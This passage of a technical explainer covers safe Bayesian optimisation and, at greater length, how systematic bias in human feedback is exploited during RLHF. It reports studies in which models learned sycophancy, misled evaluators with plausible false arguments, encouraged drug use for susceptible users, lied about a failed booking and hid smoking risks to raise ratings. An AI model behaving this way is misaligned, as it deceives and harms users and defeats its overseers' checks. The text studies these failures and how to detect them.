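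The confidence bounds need a smoothness assumption too. To calculate them, engineers have to set an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a single number that measures how large and irregular the function is under the chosen kernel. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as a width of two standard deviations. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with that width, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. They used only one test function, so the exact rate does not generalise, but the function matched the kernel, which should have made the task easier.

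The problem remains if the widths are calculated properly but nobody knows the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that safety depends on a bound on the norm, and that engineers cannot at present ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety rule uses a bound on the slope instead. Engineers may find it easier to judge how quickly performance can change, but they still need to know the bound in advance, because any trials used to estimate it would themselves have to be safe.

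*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm as the search proceeds. The method generates many random functions that fit the measurements and takes a high value among their norms as its estimate. The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution, and this assumption is also hard to verify. An estimate that is too low can permit unsafe trials, and one that is much too high can end the search early.

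Even with correct limits, SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. *BOATS* (2024) gives an example with two safe ranges, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting is 14, but a search that starts in the first range never gets there. In the running example, SafeOpt would miss a taller peak at x = 8 if J fell below the threshold on the way. *GoSafe* (2021) searches for separate safe areas by trying distant settings on a robot and switching to a backup controller if necessary. This requires enough warning to interrupt the trial, which a robot losing its balance may give but a harmful drug dose may not.

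### Safe search with human preferences

SafeOpt needs values that it can check against a threshold, but comparisons reveal only differences in value. One solution is to measure safety separately. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues introduced StageOpt in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). It first expands the safe region using numerical readings, then searches inside it, using preferences if necessary. They used StageOpt to choose electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries and report that it explored a larger safe region and found a better treatment than expert physicians. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) also separates the two kinds of information. People compare the designs, and the program observes the constraint directly.

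If there is no instrument to measure safety, people can report failures. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, a method that lets a person mark any trial as a crash. It adds artificial comparisons in which every crashed trial loses to every successful one, so the model predicts low values near the crashes. In simulations where about half of all settings crashed, CrashPBO reduced the crash rate from 30% to 11% when each new setting was compared with the best so far. When each new setting was compared with the previous trial instead, CrashPBO's crash rate was 17%.

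SafeOpt also had few crashes when its model was correct, but it explored so little that it performed no better than random search. On standard test functions, which did not match its model, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. With a real pendulum, CrashPBO failed in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for the same method without crash reports. There were too few trials to establish the size of the benefit. CrashPBO learns from crashes after they happen, so it cannot guarantee safety. It is meant for recoverable failures, such as having to reset a small drone.

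Deb and colleagues use a safety budget instead. They score an option by its probability of beating the best one available, so the highest score is 1/2. Summed over all rounds so far, the score of the better option in each pair must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total. In the running example, a baseline of x = 1 scores 0.44. If α is 0.1, one round with two terrible settings uses about as much of the budget as nine rounds with the baseline save. When the budget is too low for a risky pair, the algorithm shows the baseline with whichever promising option would be most informative. Comparing the baseline with itself would be just as safe, but the answer would be random.

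In simulations, this kept the total above the limit in every round, while versions without the budget fell below it early in nearly all settings. The rule suits recommendations, where a user can ignore the worse of two options. It would be unsafe for medical treatments if the patient had to try both, because a pair containing x = 1 and x = 10 fully meets the limit. The scores also don't show how bad a very bad option is. On this scale, x = 6 scores 0.02 and x = 10 scores almost 0, although J is 12 units lower at x = 10.

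## When human judgement is wrong in a consistent way

Safety thresholds, fixed references and budgets for bad trials all rely on people to notice when J falls, and so do the three methods of choosing the next move. Each method models an answer as the truth plus random noise, which averages out as answers accumulate. If people make the same mistake every time, the mistake remains in the average.

### A biased judge in the running example

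Suppose people judge each setting by J(x) + b(x), where b is a bias. A bias that is the same for every setting does no harm, because it cancels out in comparisons. But let b(x) = x/2, so that people increasingly overrate higher settings. They then judge by

J(x) + b(x) = 3x/2 − x²/4,

which is highest at x = 3.

| Setting x | True objective J | Bias b | Judged value J + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
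| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When people choose between x = 2 and x = 3, 56% pick x = 3, although only 44% would if they judged correctly. After about 170 answers, the engineers can wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that x = 3 is better, and more answers will make them more confident.

All three methods end up at x = 3, even with a learned reward that predicts people's answers perfectly:

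- In gradient ascent, the judged slope at x = 2 is still 0.5, so the design keeps moving until x = 3. Smaller steps only make it take longer.
- Newton's method gets the curvature right, because this bias is a straight line. From x = 0 it divides a slope of 1.5 by 0.5 and lands on x = 3 in one step.
- In Bayesian optimisation, the distribution narrows around J + b. The standard deviation at x = 3 shrinks towards zero, but it measures uncertainty about what people will say. Choosing questions well finds the wrong setting with fewer answers.

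The bias also affects safety checks. With a threshold of −1, SafeOpt would eventually classify settings as safe up to x = 6.6, where J is −4.3.

No statistical test of these answers alone could reveal the bias, because unbiased people would answer the same way if the true objective were J + b. The harm depends on the slope of the bias. If b(x) = cx, the judged optimum is at 2 + 2c, where J is c² below its peak. A slope of 0.1 lowers J by only 0.01, while a slope of 1 moves the design to x = 4, where J is no better than at the start.

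### Random, fixed, exploited and self-made errors

A fixed bias like x/2 is one of four kinds of error that engineers need to distinguish:

- *Random error* varies from answer to answer.
- *Fixed bias* depends only on the option.
- *Exploited bias* grows during optimisation, because the optimiser finds options that people overrate.
- *Changed preferences* arise when the system alters what people want, or how they judge.

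Suppose people judge x correctly, but the design has a second setting, p, that makes the design look better than it is. Each unit of p lowers J by 0.25 and adds a bias of 0.5, so the judged value rises by 0.25. If p can go from 0 to 4, the optimiser exploits the bias by raising p to 4, which increases the judged value by 1 and lowers J by 1. Engineers who had checked their judges only on designs with p = 0 would have found no bias.

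*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why human judges make the same mistakes. Sometimes the judges can't see enough. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object. More people looking at the same images would have made the same mistake. In other cases the task is too hard. People checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

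### How optimisation amplifies a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), analyses what happens when people favour replies that agree with them. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief. To rule out a lack of data as the cause, they assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly. The learned reward then scores agreement above correction on average if and only if people's choices lean towards agreement on average.

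This average is over log-odds, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, and reject it 99% of the time in the rest. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.28, so the learned reward favours correction even though most people prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs.

If the average does favour agreement, optimisation makes the model agree more often. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.4 higher than every correction. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.4/λ). A model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 60% of the time with λ = 1, 88% with λ = 0.2 and 98% with λ = 0.1. A strong penalty limits the increase but can't reverse it. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time goes to 1.5% with λ = 1, so the effect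 is much smaller when the model is already confident of the facts.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic replies as n grew, and on the others it chose less sycophantic ones. We can't determine from the scores how much of the preference for agreement came from the people who supplied the comparisons and how much from the reward models' own errors.

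The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. It subtracts a penalty, 0.4 in the example, from the reward for replies that agree with a user's false belief. This requires a program that can recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction.

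### Models that became more convincing

In the best-known experiment on exploited bias, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They knew the right answers, so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument. They also recruited 10 students who could program, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether they were judging a model from before or after RLHF.

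| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards shape policies, gives the change for the first row as −1.8. In the second row, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, so people had not become lazier. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the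 full set.

A partial replication has since weakened the case. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the program had cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually had no way of finding the right answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

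When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the learned reward rose. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. They repeated only the setting in the first row and did not repeat the human study. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

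Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the replication on the forum LessWrong. They say that training software often shortens inputs, and that real people with little time can't check long documents either. This reasonably defends the experiment as a study of judges who lack information, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing stories. The paper's measurements of people still hold for the models those people judged. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF in which the model and the reward both have access to the facts. In that setting, the replication found that training made the answers more accurate.

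### Training on users' reactions

The evidence is stronger when the judges are the system's own users. They often reward whatever pleases them at the time, and the system can use the information it has about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Within a few rounds, a safety-trained model learned to encourage drug use when the user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded.

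In another version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. Adding safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

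The researchers had instructed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, so the experiment does not measure how common such users are. In 2025, reports from two companies provided evidence from real users.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) fitted a reward model to the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in users' actual reaction rates, so r̂ predicted users' reactions accurately. In a test with at least a million prompts for each version, optimising r̂ alongside helpfulness and safety raised Love reactions by 9.7% when r̂ had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one.

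The helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. People often used the Love reaction to end a conversation on a friendly note, and too much optimisation led the model to repeat closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The helpfulness and safety scores came from other learned rewards, so they don't measure J directly, but they showed a decline that Love reactions alone would have hidden.

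The second case was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

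Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident, since the users' approval was part of the problem. Wider use exposed the fault within days, but by then OpenAI had updated a product that had 500 million weekly users according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

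OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when its metrics are good. The update combined several changes, so OpenAI's account is not a controlled experiment, but it confirms that a biased user signal can pass the usual checks in a real product.

### When the system changes what people want

Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier explanation in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That can include changes in the users themselves.

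Suppose people in the running example get used to whatever they have, so that their favourite setting becomes 2 + x/2, where x is the current setting. At x = 0 they want x = 2. Once they have it they want x = 3, and then x = 3.5. People approve every move, and the design approaches x = 4. If their preferences keep the same shape and only the peak moves, long-standing users will prefer x = 4 to x = 2 by 73% to 27%, while new users will prefer x = 2 by the same margin.

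A fixed reference no longer helps, because the people comparing the design with it have changed. Engineers can detect the change by also asking people who have never used the system, or by keeping users' answers from before they started using it. They still have to decide whose answers count. By the definition of J, the change is an improvement if users have gained a taste they would endorse on reflection, and a loss if they have developed a dependence they would regret, but neither group's choices show which has happened.

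In one task, Williams and colleagues simulated users who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers accept that this set-up is unrealistic, so the result shows only that training can find such a strategy when it raises ratings.

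### Judging after the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. They scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the assistant trained on ratings collected straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when none did.

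To correct this, Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and they show the result to the judge before the rating. With this change, the true score rose during training and became positive. The assistant can raise a customer's expectations, but it cannot influence the simulation, which does not take its reply as input. Most of the judges and customers were language models, though Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with people.

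A judge with hindsight can detect false promises whose consequences appear within the simulated period, but not harm that develops more slowly or that the judge doesn't recognise. If the simulation consistently overrates one product, the assistant will learn to recommend it. This bias would be fixed, which makes it easier to measure than one that grows as the assistant becomes more persuasive.

### Assistance, audits and known answers

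A second model can also help judges by pointing out flaws, writing tests for a program, splitting a task into smaller parts or arguing the opposite side. This can expose mistakes that people miss but recognise when shown. In the running example, halving the bias to x/4 would move the judged optimum to x = 2.5 and cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.06. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that learned from the same judgements may share their bias.

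A judge gets little help from challenging the model, for example by asking "are you sure?", because the model may adopt the judge's error. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may back down when a person wrongly objects, and that from the outside this looks the same as correcting a real mistake.

In an independent audit, people with more time, more expertise or no stake in the answer judge some of the same questions. If the auditors are unbiased, 44% of them choose x = 3 over x = 2, compared with 56% of the ordinary judges. With about 90 answers from each group, the engineers have an even chance of detecting this difference at 95% confidence. If they compare x = 0 with x = 4 instead, they need fewer than ten answers from each group, because 88% of the judges but only half of the auditors prefer x = 4. If the engineers can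 assume that the bias varies linearly with x, they can estimate it and subtract it from all the ordinary judges' answers.

An audit reveals only the difference between the two groups' biases. If the auditors have a bias of x/4, they split evenly between x = 2 and x = 3, and half of the error stays hidden. It is therefore worth choosing auditors who are independent of the original judges. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who judge replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than separate judges do, because people may share the misconceptions in the prompts they write.

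Auditors also have to check the right conversations. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. The model's written reasoning may not help, since Williams and colleagues found that their models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Examining a model's internal activity is not yet dependable either. A detector that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models.

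Where the right answer is available, checking against it avoids the human bias altogether. Mathematical proofs, complete test suites and measured outcomes can all provide this check. When Wen and colleagues used the true answers as the reward in training, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But the check has to cover what matters. Their programming experiment used two simple tests that were also objective, but the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and still failed the task.
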